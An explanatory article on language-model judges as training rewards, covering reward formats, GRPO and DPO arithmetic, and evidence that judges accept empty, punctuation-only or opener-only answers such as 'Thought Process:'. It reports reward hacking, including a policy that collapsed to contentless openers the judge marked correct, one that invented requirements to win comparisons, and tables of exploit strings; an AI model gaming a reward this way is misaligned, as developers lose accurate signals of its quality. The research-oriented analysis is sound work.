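# Language-model judges as rewards in preference fine-tuning, and why they can reward empty or punctuation-only answers

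## Preference fine-tuning and language models as judges

A language-model judge is a language model whose verdicts serve as rewards for training another model. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a run in which the model being trained ended up replying "Thought Process:" to almost every question. The judge marked about nine in ten of the replies correct.

A reply like that is a contentless answer, meaning one that is blank, only punctuation, or an opening phrase with nothing after it. The judge in that run accepted these replies even though it had a reference answer (a known correct answer) to compare them with. Most of the direct evidence on contentless answers comes from judges that are given a reference answer, and there is less on judges that choose the better of two answers.

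The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, the policy produces a completion (an answer, in most of what follows), and some procedure assigns the completion a number, called the reward. Training then makes the policy more likely to produce completions with high rewards. Preference fine-tuning comes after pretraining on a large body of text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, where the policy learns to imitate example answers, so the policy can already write fluently. The method is based on the observation that people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

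In its original form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes two answers to one prompt and a person picks the better. Developers collect tens of thousands of these choices and fit a reward model to them, a network that gives any single answer a score $r$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

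$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Once the reward model predicts human choices reasonably well, it replaces the people, and the policy is trained to get higher scores from it.

### From human raters to AI feedback

Human choices are expensive, and developers have to collect new ones whenever they change what they want from the model. Raters can also reward the wrong thing. Anthropic's early assistant often refused to answer controversial questions because crowdworkers had favoured evasive replies to harmful prompts, so answers that said very little were being rewarded before AI judges were used. In response, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used a model to make the harmlessness comparisons.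 The policy wrote two answers to a harmful prompt, and a language model chose the one that better fitted a principle from a list of about ten. The researchers trained the reward model on these choices and on human choices about helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to assistants trained on human labels for harm.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) like for like, which the previous experiment did not do. It covered summarization and two dialogue tasks. For summaries, human evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI choices to the supervised starting model 71% of the time, against 73% for the policy trained on human choices. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither gap was statistically significant. AI feedback did better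 on harmlessness, with 88% of replies rated harmless against 76% for human feedback. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

They also tried "direct" RLAIF, a simpler method that is more relevant here. It uses a general-purpose language model to rate each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the rating is the reward. This avoids using a separate reward model, which learns from answers the starting policy wrote and so becomes less reliable as the policy changes. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time. This is good evidence that a judge can stand in for people on ordinary answers, but it doesn't show how the same judge would treat kinds of answers that hardly ever appeared in the comparison with human raters.

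The two versions use the two standard formats: pairwise judging, in which the judge picks the better of two answers, and pointwise judging, in which it grades a single answer. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Justice or Prejudice?* that a judge has trouble giving an objective pointwise score without a reference answer, and that pairwise comparison eases the problem. The other common fix is to give the judge a reference answer, at least where a correct answer exists.

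According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), AI feedback began with pairwise preferences. It has since spread to rubrics, lists of criteria that a judge checks one at a time, and developers now use several of these methods together. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, describes a training stage that covers more than 20 kinds of task. Some of the rewards come from fixed rules and some from a reward model fitted to human preferences. For others, the developers prompt Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an earlier model of theirs, to score the policy's answer against a reference answer. They do this because fixed rules reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. The same model accepted "Thought Process:" as the judge in Zhao and colleagues' run, though there it gave yes-or-no verdicts on a different policy.

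Research from 2026 uses judges to score longer and more open-ended answers. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains a model to write research reports. A judge scores each report from 0 to 4 on every criterion in a rubric, and the weighted average of those scores is the largest part of the reward, with smaller parts for format, citations and tool use. *Rubricon* (2026) trains a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,204 health prompts in a similar way, with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as the judge. The same Gemini model also grades the final results, but with different rubrics, written by experts. The different rubrics give some protection, but if Gemini overrated some kind of bad answer, that error could raise both the training reward and the final grade. A gold grader is a more trusted grader that developers keep out of training and use only to measure results. It is therefore more useful when it is a different model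 or a person.

### How rewards change the policy

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), used in both the Qwen3 work and *DEEPRUBRIC*, judges each answer's reward against the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. The policy answers the prompt several times, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

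The table shows four answers to "What is 17 × 6?", of which one is right, two are wrong and one is contentless. It gives each answer's advantage under an accurate judge and under a judge that accepts the contentless answer.

| Answer | Reward, accurate judge | Advantage | Reward, fooled judge | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1 |
| 96 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| 112 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |
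| Thought process: | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1 |

When the judge wrongly rewards the contentless answer, all four advantages change. Training now reinforces that answer as strongly as the correct one, reinforces the correct one less than it should, and penalizes the two genuine but wrong attempts more heavily. If all four answers earn the same reward, whether or not they are correct, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

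Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without using a numerical reward. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. People or a judge can choose which answer is preferred. In the basic version, the pairs are fixed before training begins, so a judge's tendency to favor contentless answers can do direct harm only if some of the pairs contain them. In GRPO, by contrast, the judge scores new answers throughout training as the policy changes.

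Most of these methods also include some restraint on how far the policy may drift. The common one is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

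where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The price can be low. Suppose training has made some answer 100 times as probable as it was at the start. The divergence charges that answer the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6, and with $\beta$ at 0.01 (the initial setting in the "Thought Process:" run) the cost is about 0.05. Against a reward of 1, that is hardly a deterrent.

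### Random and systematic error

A judge that accepts or rejects answers has a true positive rate (TPR), the share of correct answers it accepts, and a false positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers it accepts. If it grades five correct and five wrong answers, and accepts four of the correct ones and one of the wrong ones, its TPR is 80% and its FPR is 20%.

Researchers also measure the FPR for one particular wrong string. For example, they submit "Solution" as the answer to a thousand different questions and count how often the judge accepts it. A judge might accept "Solution" 90% of the time and still have a low FPR on wrong answers in general, because hardly any of the wrong answers in the test set are "Solution". At the start of training, both the string's FPR and its propensity, which is how often the policy produces it, matter. Their product is the string's exposure. For example,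 a string that makes up 1% of the policy's answers and has an FPR of 90% has an exposure of 0.9%.

People call a judge "noisy" in two different situations. One is random error, where the mistakes don't depend on what the answer contains. If the judge above errs at random, a correct answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong answer earns 0.2, whatever the wrong answer looks like. The policy needs more samples to learn from such a judge, but correct answers still earn more on average as long as the TPR is above the FPR.

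The other is systematic error, where mistakes recur for a particular kind of answer. Suppose the same judge accepts "Solution" 90% of the time. A policy that answers every question correctly gets an average reward of 0.8, while one that always replies "Solution" gets 0.9. More samples make this worse because they show more reliably which reply gets the higher reward. The problem would barely affect the judge's measured accuracy on a test set of ordinary answers.

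Judges do make systematic errors on answers with content. Ye and colleagues catalogued twelve judge biases, most of which they tested in pairwise judging. The biases include favoring answers in a certain position, longer answers, and answers that cite an authority, even an invented one. They tested for bias by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as padding an answer or adding a fake book citation, and checking whether the verdict changed. Lee and colleagues found position bias in their own judges, especially the smaller ones. Because they knew which error to cancel, they could correct for it by asking about each pair in both orders and averaging the results.

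### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. Some researchers use the term only when true quality falls, which others call overoptimization. Neither requires the policy to plan or intend anything, because training makes high-reward answers more probable, including those the judge should have rejected.

An early measurement comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels would have been too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so the researchers replaced them with labels from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxy models and used the gold model to check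 whether the answers had really improved. Both scores rose at first, but with further optimization the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell.

With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is not the price in the KL penalty). Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and about the same $\alpha$, so the policy could move further before the gold score began to drop, and the peak was higher. The decline still came.

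Random error alone is unlikely to have caused that decline. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy equal to the true reward plus independent noise. If the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward on average, so raising the proxy reward should not lower the true reward. Their gold scores did fall, so either the noise did not fit these assumptions or something other than noise contributed. They attribute most of the fall to proxies failing on answers unlike those in their training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy keeps rewarding length even after extra length stops helping.

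A KL penalty did not fix this in their experiments. It had much the same effect as ending the run sooner, stopping the policy earlier on the same curve, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Methods that do without a reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

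All of this evidence comes from pairwise preferences, and the errors in it favour overly long answers. Training can push a policy towards long answers or empty ones, depending on which mistakes its judge makes.

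## How a judge's verdict becomes a reward

A judge's verdict is a word, a grade or a choice between two answers, but GRPO needs a numerical reward for every answer. How developers convert verdicts into numbers determines which answers tie and how much a mistaken verdict changes the reward. An example with one prompt and four sampled answers shows the arithmetic.

The prompt is "Why do we always see the same side of the Moon?", and the reference answer is "The Moon turns once on its axis for every orbit of Earth." The policy samples these answers:

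- Full: "The Moon turns once per orbit. Earth's tidal pull slowed its spin until the two matched."
- Brief: "It turns once per orbit."
- Wrong: "The Moon doesn't turn."
- Contentless: "Thought process:"

The table shows the reward each answer would earn in each format, with its GRPO advantage in parentheses. The verdicts are hypothetical and assume a fairly good judge that never rates the contentless answer above a correct one.

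| Answer | Yes or no | Most likely score | Expected score | Rubric | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 (+1.00) | 8 (+0.98) | 8.00 (+1.14) | 1.0 (+1.27) | 1.00 (+1.34) |
| Brief | 1 (+1.00) | 8 (+0.98) | 7.15 (+0.85) | 0.7 (+0.66) | 0.67 (+0.45) |
| Wrong | 0 (−1.00) | 2 (−0.70) | 1.90 (−0.98) | −0.2 (−1.17) | 0.33 (−0.45) |
| Contentless | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.26) | 1.80 (−1.01) | 0.0 (−0.76) | 0.00 (−1.34) |

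The scale of the judge's scores doesn't matter, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores out of 9 and scores out of 1 give the same advantages, provided the relative spacing within the group is the same.

### Yes-or-no verdicts

When a reference answer is available, the simplest reward is 1 if the judge grades the answer correct and 0 if it doesn't. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this reward for factual questions. GPT-4o compares each answer with the reference, using the grading template from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. An answer graded "A", for correct, gets a reward of 1. The template has separate grades for wrong answers and replies that don't attempt the question, but both get a reward of 0.

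In the Moon example, this reward can't separate the wrong answer from the contentless one, or the full answer from the brief one.

### Scores from 0 to 9

A score can separate answers that a yes-or-no verdict treats alike. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, have a judge grade each answer from 0 to 9 without a reference answer. The obvious reward is the score that the judge is most likely to write. They use the expected score instead:

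$$s = \sum_{x=0}^{9} x \, p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability that the judge assigns to score $x$. Suppose that for the full answer the judge assigns 20% to a score of 7, 60% to 8 and 20% to 9. The expected score is 8.0. For the brief answer it assigns 25% to 6, 35% to 7 and 40% to 8. The most likely score is again 8, but the expected score is 7.15, which breaks the tie.

Expected scores also agree better with human choices. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the expected score with the most likely score on fixed sets of answer pairs, and the expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. On the RewardBench test set, the most likely score tied on 17% of pairs with GPT-4o as the pointwise judge and on 35% with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The expected score was right in about 70% of those ties. Its advantage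 shrinks when the judge writes out its reasoning first, because the judge then puts nearly all its probability on one score. They trained no policies, so the results cover only accuracy.

The expected score also reflects the judge's uncertainty. Suppose the judge gives "Thought process:" a score of 0 with 80% probability and 9 with 20% probability. The most likely score is 0, which ignores the chance of a mistaken 9, but the expected score is 1.8, almost the same as the wrong answer's 1.9. If the probability of a 9 rose to 60%, the expected score would rise to 5.4, while the most likely score would jump to 9, which is full marks.

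### Rubrics

For rubrics, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, a paper from September 2026, write the reward as

$$r = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, \mathbb{1}[z_k = \text{True}]}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(w_k, 0)}$$

where $z_k$ is the judge's verdict on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the verdict is true and 0 otherwise. Weights can be negative, for things an answer should not do.

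A rubric for the Moon question might give 5 points for saying that the Moon turns once per orbit, 3 for the tidal cause and 2 for a clear statement, and subtract 4 for saying that the Moon doesn't turn. The positive weights add up to 10, so the full answer earns 10/10 and the brief one 7/10. The wrong answer is clear but says that the Moon doesn't turn, so it earns (2 − 4)/10, or −0.2. The contentless answer earns 0.

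The answer with no content therefore ranks above the wrong one, even though the judge made no mistake. A reply that claims nothing can't incur a penalty. Criteria that reward avoiding an error, such as "does not claim that the Moon is motionless", would make this worse because a blank reply meets them.

*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) allows only non-negative weights. The judge gives each criterion a score from zero to its full weight, and the reward is the sum of the scores divided by the sum of the weights. Without the penalty, the wrong answer would earn 0.2 and the contentless one 0, so the wrong answer would again rank higher.

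They also show why several criteria help against random error. If each criterion's error is independent and has variance $\tau^2$, the variance of the reward's error is

$$\tau^2 \, \frac{\sum_k w_k^2}{\left(\sum_k w_k\right)^2}$$

Weights of 5, 3 and 2 reduce the variance to 38% of $\tau^2$. Bhattarai and colleagues point out that systematic or correlated errors do not average out this way. If a judge wrongly gives "Thought process:" a high score on one criterion, it may well do the same on the others.

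### Win rates within a group

A pairwise judge gives no score, so developers have to build one from its choices. Liu and colleagues compare each answer with every other answer in its GRPO group and use the share of comparisons it wins:

$$r(y_i) = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}\left[J(y_i, y_j) = y_i\right]$$

$G$ is the number of answers in the group, and $J$ returns the answer the judge prefers. The full answer beats the other three and gets a reward of 1. The brief answer gets 2/3, the wrong one 1/3 and the contentless one 0.

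Every comparison produces one win, so the rewards in a group always average one half. (Liu and colleagues give the average as zero, which is true only after GRPO subtracts the mean.) A win rate therefore doesn't measure absolute quality. If all four answers had no content, an accurate pointwise judge would give four zeros and the policy would learn nothing from the group. A pairwise judge that has to choose would still pick winners, and training would reinforce them.

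Pairwise judging separates close answers better than pointwise scoring. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had a judge assess the same pairs both ways. Pointwise scores tied on 59.8% of the pairs, compared with 3.9% for pairwise verdicts, and the pairwise verdicts also led to better choices. The test covered only choosing the better of two finished answers and involved no training.

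### Position bias, swapping and ties

Position bias can decide a close comparison. In log-odds, zero is an even choice and a positive number favours the full answer. Suppose the judge favours the full answer over the brief one by 0.4 on content, and adds 1.0 for whichever answer comes first. With the full answer first, the total is 1.4 and the full answer wins. With the brief answer first, the total is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6 and the brief answer wins. If the software asked only in that second order, the brief answer would earn a reward of 1 and the full one 2/3.

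Developers commonly address this by showing the judge the two answers in both orders, as Lee and colleagues did. When the two verdicts disagree, developers can call the result a tie and give each answer half a win, so the full and brief answers both earn 2.5/3, or 0.83. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) drops tied answers from the update. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) chooses the winner at random, though it uses the judge to select finished answers, not to train a policy.

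Treating every disagreement as a tie discards how strongly the judge leaned each way. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds the log-odds from the two orders. In the example, the sum is 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8, so the full answer wins. The bonus for first place cancels out, but the cancellation is exact only if the bonus is the same size in both orders.

The experiments use image generators and a judge that compares pictures. When the judge compared each pair in only one order, shuffling a group of eight images changed the top pick in 48.4% of groups. Comparing each pair in both orders and counting votes cut this to 15.6%, and adding the log-odds instead cut it to zero. Training with the summed log-odds also produced a better image generator than training with the one-order comparisons.

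Swapping the order of the two answers removes only the errors that depend on order. If a judge prefers a contentless answer such as "Thought process:" to a wrong answer in both orders, the verdicts agree and the contentless answer still wins.

### The cost of comparing every pair

A group of $G$ answers contains $G(G-1)/2$ pairs. Judging each pair in both orders takes $G(G-1)$ calls, so the number of calls grows with the square of the group size.

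| Answers in group | Pointwise calls | Every pair, one order | Every pair, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 |
| 32 | 32 | 496 | 992 |

Bhattarai and colleagues sample 32 answers to each of 64 prompts at every training step, which takes 2,048 pointwise calls. Comparing every pair of answers to the same prompt in both orders would take 63,488 calls. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with a pointwise one on the same hardware.

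Cao and colleagues limit the number of judge calls by splitting each group of answers into random pairs. Each answer is compared with only one other, so the number of calls grows in proportion to the group's size. A winner earns a fixed reward multiplied by the length of the shortest winner divided by its own length. This scaling is meant to discourage padding, but if a two-word contentless reply won its pair, a 200-word winner in the same group would earn a hundredth as much from this part of the reward.

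Knockout tournaments also reduce the number of judge calls. A tournament among eight answers takes seven matches. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeats the tournament and adds up each answer's wins. Three repeats take 21 calls, while comparing every pair once, in one order, takes 28. The paper trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to write research reports, using a judge that had a rubric but no reference answer. After one pass through the training data, the policy trained on win rates scored 46.25, against 42.79 for the best pointwise reward. After the second pass, the two formats scored about the same, at 50.57 and 50.71.

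The tournament rewards reached the highest scores, around 55, but the results were inconsistent. With three repeats, the score fell from 52.28 to 47.81 between the first and second pass, while with four it rose from 46.33 to 55.04. Differences of a few points between formats may therefore be due to chance. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was both the training judge and the final grader.

Showing the judge the whole group at once and asking for a ranking takes even less compute. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) does this for answers that have already passed a correctness check. If the judge ranks one answer first, two tied behind it and one last, they score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, as they would from separate comparisons. The correctness check helps because an answer with no content has to pass it before it can earn any reward from the ranking.

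When a judge ranks all the answers in one call, its verdict on each answer depends on the rest of the list. When Chang and colleagues had eight images ranked together, shuffling them changed the top pick in 62.5% of groups. Replacing one inferior image with another could also change which of the other seven the judge preferred. If judges of text behave the same way, an answer with no content could affect the other answers' rewards even when the judge ranks it last.

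### Preferred and rejected answers for DPO

With $y_w$ as the preferred answer and $y_l$ as the rejected one, the DPO loss for a pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model, and $\beta$ controls how closely the loss ties the policy to the starting model. Before training, both fractions equal 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. With $\beta$ at 0.1, making the preferred answer twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable lowers the loss to 0.626.

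The four Moon answers can supply several pairs. Pairing the best with the worst makes the full answer preferred and "Thought process:" rejected, which trains the policy away from contentless replies. Pairing the wrong answer with the contentless one is riskier. If the judge picks "Thought process:", the loss treats it the same as a correct answer, because the formula doesn't include how good the winner was or how sure the judge was. If a developer uses the most likely scores, the full and brief answers tie and produce no pair.

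### Unreadable verdicts and blank answers

All of these formulas require a usable verdict, but judges don't always return one. When Liu and colleagues trained judges to imitate a larger model's reasoning, 5–10% of the judges' outputs were badly formed, for example because they repeated themselves or never stopped. Further training brought this below 1%.

When a judge fails to return a readable verdict, many systems give the answer a score of zero. Bhattarai and colleagues require the judge to return its scores in a fixed format, and they give the answer a reward of 0 if the output breaks that format. According to NVIDIA's *nemo_gym.judge*, documentation for a reinforcement learning toolkit, an answer gets 0.0 if the call to the judge fails, for instance because it timed out, and goes into a separate file that the summary statistics leave out. If the judge replies but the software can't read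 a verdict in the reply, the answer counts as wrong. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for its fine-tuning service, lists separate error flags for when the judge refuses, its server fails or the software can't read its output.

Pairwise judges need a different value for a failed judgment, because zero can mean that the first answer won. In TRL, a widely used training library, a judge returns 0 or 1 for the position of the better answer. Hugging Face's *Judges*, which documents this part of the library, specifies that a failed judgment returns −1 and that the developer has to handle it. Otherwise, code that used −1 directly as a list index would pick the second answer as the winner, because −1 refers to the last item in a Python list. In the evaluation tool described in Microsoft's *Grader*, the software reminds the judge of the required format up to twice before giving up.

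Any default reward can favor or penalize an answer regardless of its quality. Zero is the lowest reward in a yes-or-no format, but in the Moon rubric it is higher than the −0.2 that the wrong answer should have received. Kerb, a small evaluation library, uses a more favorable default, giving half the maximum score when a call to the judge fails. If a training system did the same on the 0-to-9 scale, an answer whose call failed would earn 4.5, well above the wrong answer's 2. If some kind of answer regularly caused failures, the policy would learn to produce it whenever its genuine attempts to answer scored lower.

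The judge can return a readable verdict even when the policy's answer is blank. Software typically pastes the answer into a template. Kerb's template puts it after the words "Output to Evaluate:", so if the answer is blank, the judge receives that label with nothing after it. The judge's verdict then determines the blank answer's reward, unless the developer has set a rule that applies first.

Developers do set such rules for format. *RLAR* (2026) gives zero reward to any answer whose reasoning is not enclosed in the required tags. This rule would give zero to a blank reply, but not to one with the required tags followed by "Thought process:". Yang and colleagues add a format reward, which is 0 or 1, to a tournament reward that ranges from 0 to 1. A contentless reply that passes the format check but loses every match therefore gets a total of 1, the same as a report that wins every match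 but breaks the format.

### Which protocols train better policies

Zhang and colleagues tested how much these choices matter for pointwise rubric judging, again without reference answers. They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical and scientific questions, using GRPO with eight answers per prompt. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained policies on two test sets in each field, giving 16 comparisons for each choice of protocol.

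Rating each criterion from 0 to 10 produced a better policy than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of the 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight that used the stronger judge. But in 11 of the 16, the difference was no larger than the standard deviation across repeated runs. Ratings did better in four of the other five.

Ratings probably help because they produce fewer ties. Under true-or-false verdicts, 26% to 38% of the answer pairs in a group had identical rewards, and ratings lowered that share in every setting. Ratings were not more accurate than verdicts. With the stronger judge, they were less accurate in all four settings, measured against the consensus of three larger models, yet the policies trained on them were usually better. The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues gave ratings partial credit for being close and gave true-or-false verdicts none. Still, it is a reason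 not to choose a training judge on accuracy alone.

Asking the judge for its verdict before its critique gave the best policy in 12 of the 16 settings, counting two ties for first place. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it. Judges that gave the verdict first were more likely to pass a criterion than judges that wrote the critique first, whether or not the answer met it. The protocol with the best average results therefore had a higher false positive rate, which the study did not measure for contentless answers.

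Judging all the criteria in one call saves money, but it gave the better policy in only 6 of the 16 comparisons. The smaller judge became more lenient when it was given the whole rubric, especially on criteria near the beginning and middle of the list. On science questions, the share of tied pairs under that judge rose from 32.5% to 57.0% for one policy and from 26.3% to 63.6% for the other.

### Pairwise judging and bias

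Comparing two answers side by side can strengthen a judge's existing biases. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested judges on two sets of answer pairs with human verdicts. The ordinary pairs came from MT-Bench, a collection of typical chatbot answers. In the adversarial pairs, from LLMBar, one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. The table gives each judge's accuracy in per cent.

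| Judge | Adversarial, pointwise | Adversarial, pairwise | Ordinary, pointwise | Ordinary, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

For all four judges, pairwise judging was more accurate than pointwise judging on ordinary pairs and less accurate on adversarial ones. Its disadvantage on adversarial pairs shrank from 16 points for the weakest judge to 2 for the strongest, so it may be even smaller for current models. Part of its advantage on ordinary pairs may come from ties, which would have lowered the pointwise judges' accuracy because they used single scores there, rather than the expected scores they used on adversarial pairs.

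Jeong and colleagues read the judges' explanations for 100 mistaken pairwise verdicts, and 64 of the explanations correctly described what was wrong with the answer the judge went on to choose. When GPT-4o-mini analysed each answer separately before comparing them, its accuracy rose from 68.0% to 78.1% on adversarial pairs but fell from 67.2% to 64.1% on ordinary pairs.

These results leave open how pairwise judges treat contentless answers. The bad answers in LLMBar are polished, and a real answer next to "Thought process:" might make the missing content easier to notice. The experiment also didn't train a policy, and training gives a policy many chances to find whatever a judge overrates. Liu and colleagues did train policies with pairwise judges, and one policy learned to win comparisons by inventing extra requirements that its own answer met.

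## Judges that accept blank, punctuation-only and opener-only answers

The best-documented case of a judge rewarding contentless answers is the run by Zhao and colleagues that ended in "Thought Process:".

### The run that collapsed

Zhao and colleagues trained the policy, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters called Qwen2.5-7B, on 30,000 questions from WebInstructSub, a collection of questions and answers drawn from the web. The policy wrote four answers to each question. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each answer with a reference answer and gave a yes-or-no verdict. They trained with REINFORCE, an older and simpler relative of GRPO, and normalized the rewards. The policy saw each question once, in about 234 batches of 128 questions.

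During training, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), although the settings allowed up to 1,024, and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. For comparison, the researchers show a run that did not collapse, which went very differently.

They then gave the finished policy 5,000 other questions from the same collection. It answered 94.26% of them with "Thought Process:" and another 3.00% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." Nearly all the rest were variants such as "To solve this problem, follow these steps:", with no steps after the colon. The judge accepted about 90% of these replies, so a developer looking only at the reward would have thought the policy answered about nine in ten questions correctly.

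This was a single run, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the same settings lead to a collapse. The run shows that a policy can learn to exploit the judge's error, but not how likely that is. They tested separately whether other judges make the same mistake.

### Ten strings and twelve judges

This audit tested the judges with ten fixed strings and involved no policy training. Each string was submitted as the answer to every question in five test sets, and the judges again had reference answers. Four of the strings were a blank space, a period, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and counterparts of "Solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

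Three of the test sets are mathematical: GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH (high-school problems) and AIME (competition problems from 1983 to 2024). The other two, Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning, cover general knowledge and reasoning. The five sets hold 18,252 questions, and each judge gave 182,520 verdicts, ten per question. Every "yes" verdict was an error.

The prompt for the general-purpose judges told them to answer NO if the solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. The table shows how often, in per cent, they and three specialized judges answered yes anyway.

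| Judge | Average FPR | Worst FPR | Where the worst occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 | Blank space, AIME |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9 | 92.0 | Blank space, AIME |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 | "Thought process:", GSM8K; "Solution", AIME |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3 | 54.1 | "Thought process:", Multi-subject |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 | "Solution", MATH |
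| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 | Blank space, MATH |
| General-Verifier | 9.7 | 87.0 | "Thought process:", AIME |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1 | 11.5 | Blank space, NaturalReasoning |

Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM are models that their developers fine-tuned to check answers against a reference. The table leaves out two more judges of this kind, which Zhao and colleagues trained to reject blank, punctuation-only and opener-only answers. Those two averaged under 1%.

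For training, the worst case matters more than the average, because a policy can exploit a judge with a single string that the judge accepts. General-Verifier has one of the lower averages in the table, yet it accepts "Thought process:" on 87.0% of AIME problems. Testing on only one set of questions can miss the problem, since Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 0.0% of the Multi-subject questions but on 57.7% of the MATH problems.

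Strings that look interchangeable to a person can get very different results. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted a blank space 35.9% of the time, a colon 24.4%, a period 12.3% and a comma 0.3%. (The "up to 35%" that the researchers give for punctuation in their text is the figure for the blank space in their table.)

Banning a list of strings would not be enough either. The researchers used a text-embedding model to search about 1.5 million short sentences and dictionary entries for those closest in meaning to the three English openers, then tried six of the matches on GPT-4o. It accepted "Let's do this step by step." on 50.0% of GSM8K questions and "mental process" on 16.1%. It accepted each of the six at least occasionally on every test set.

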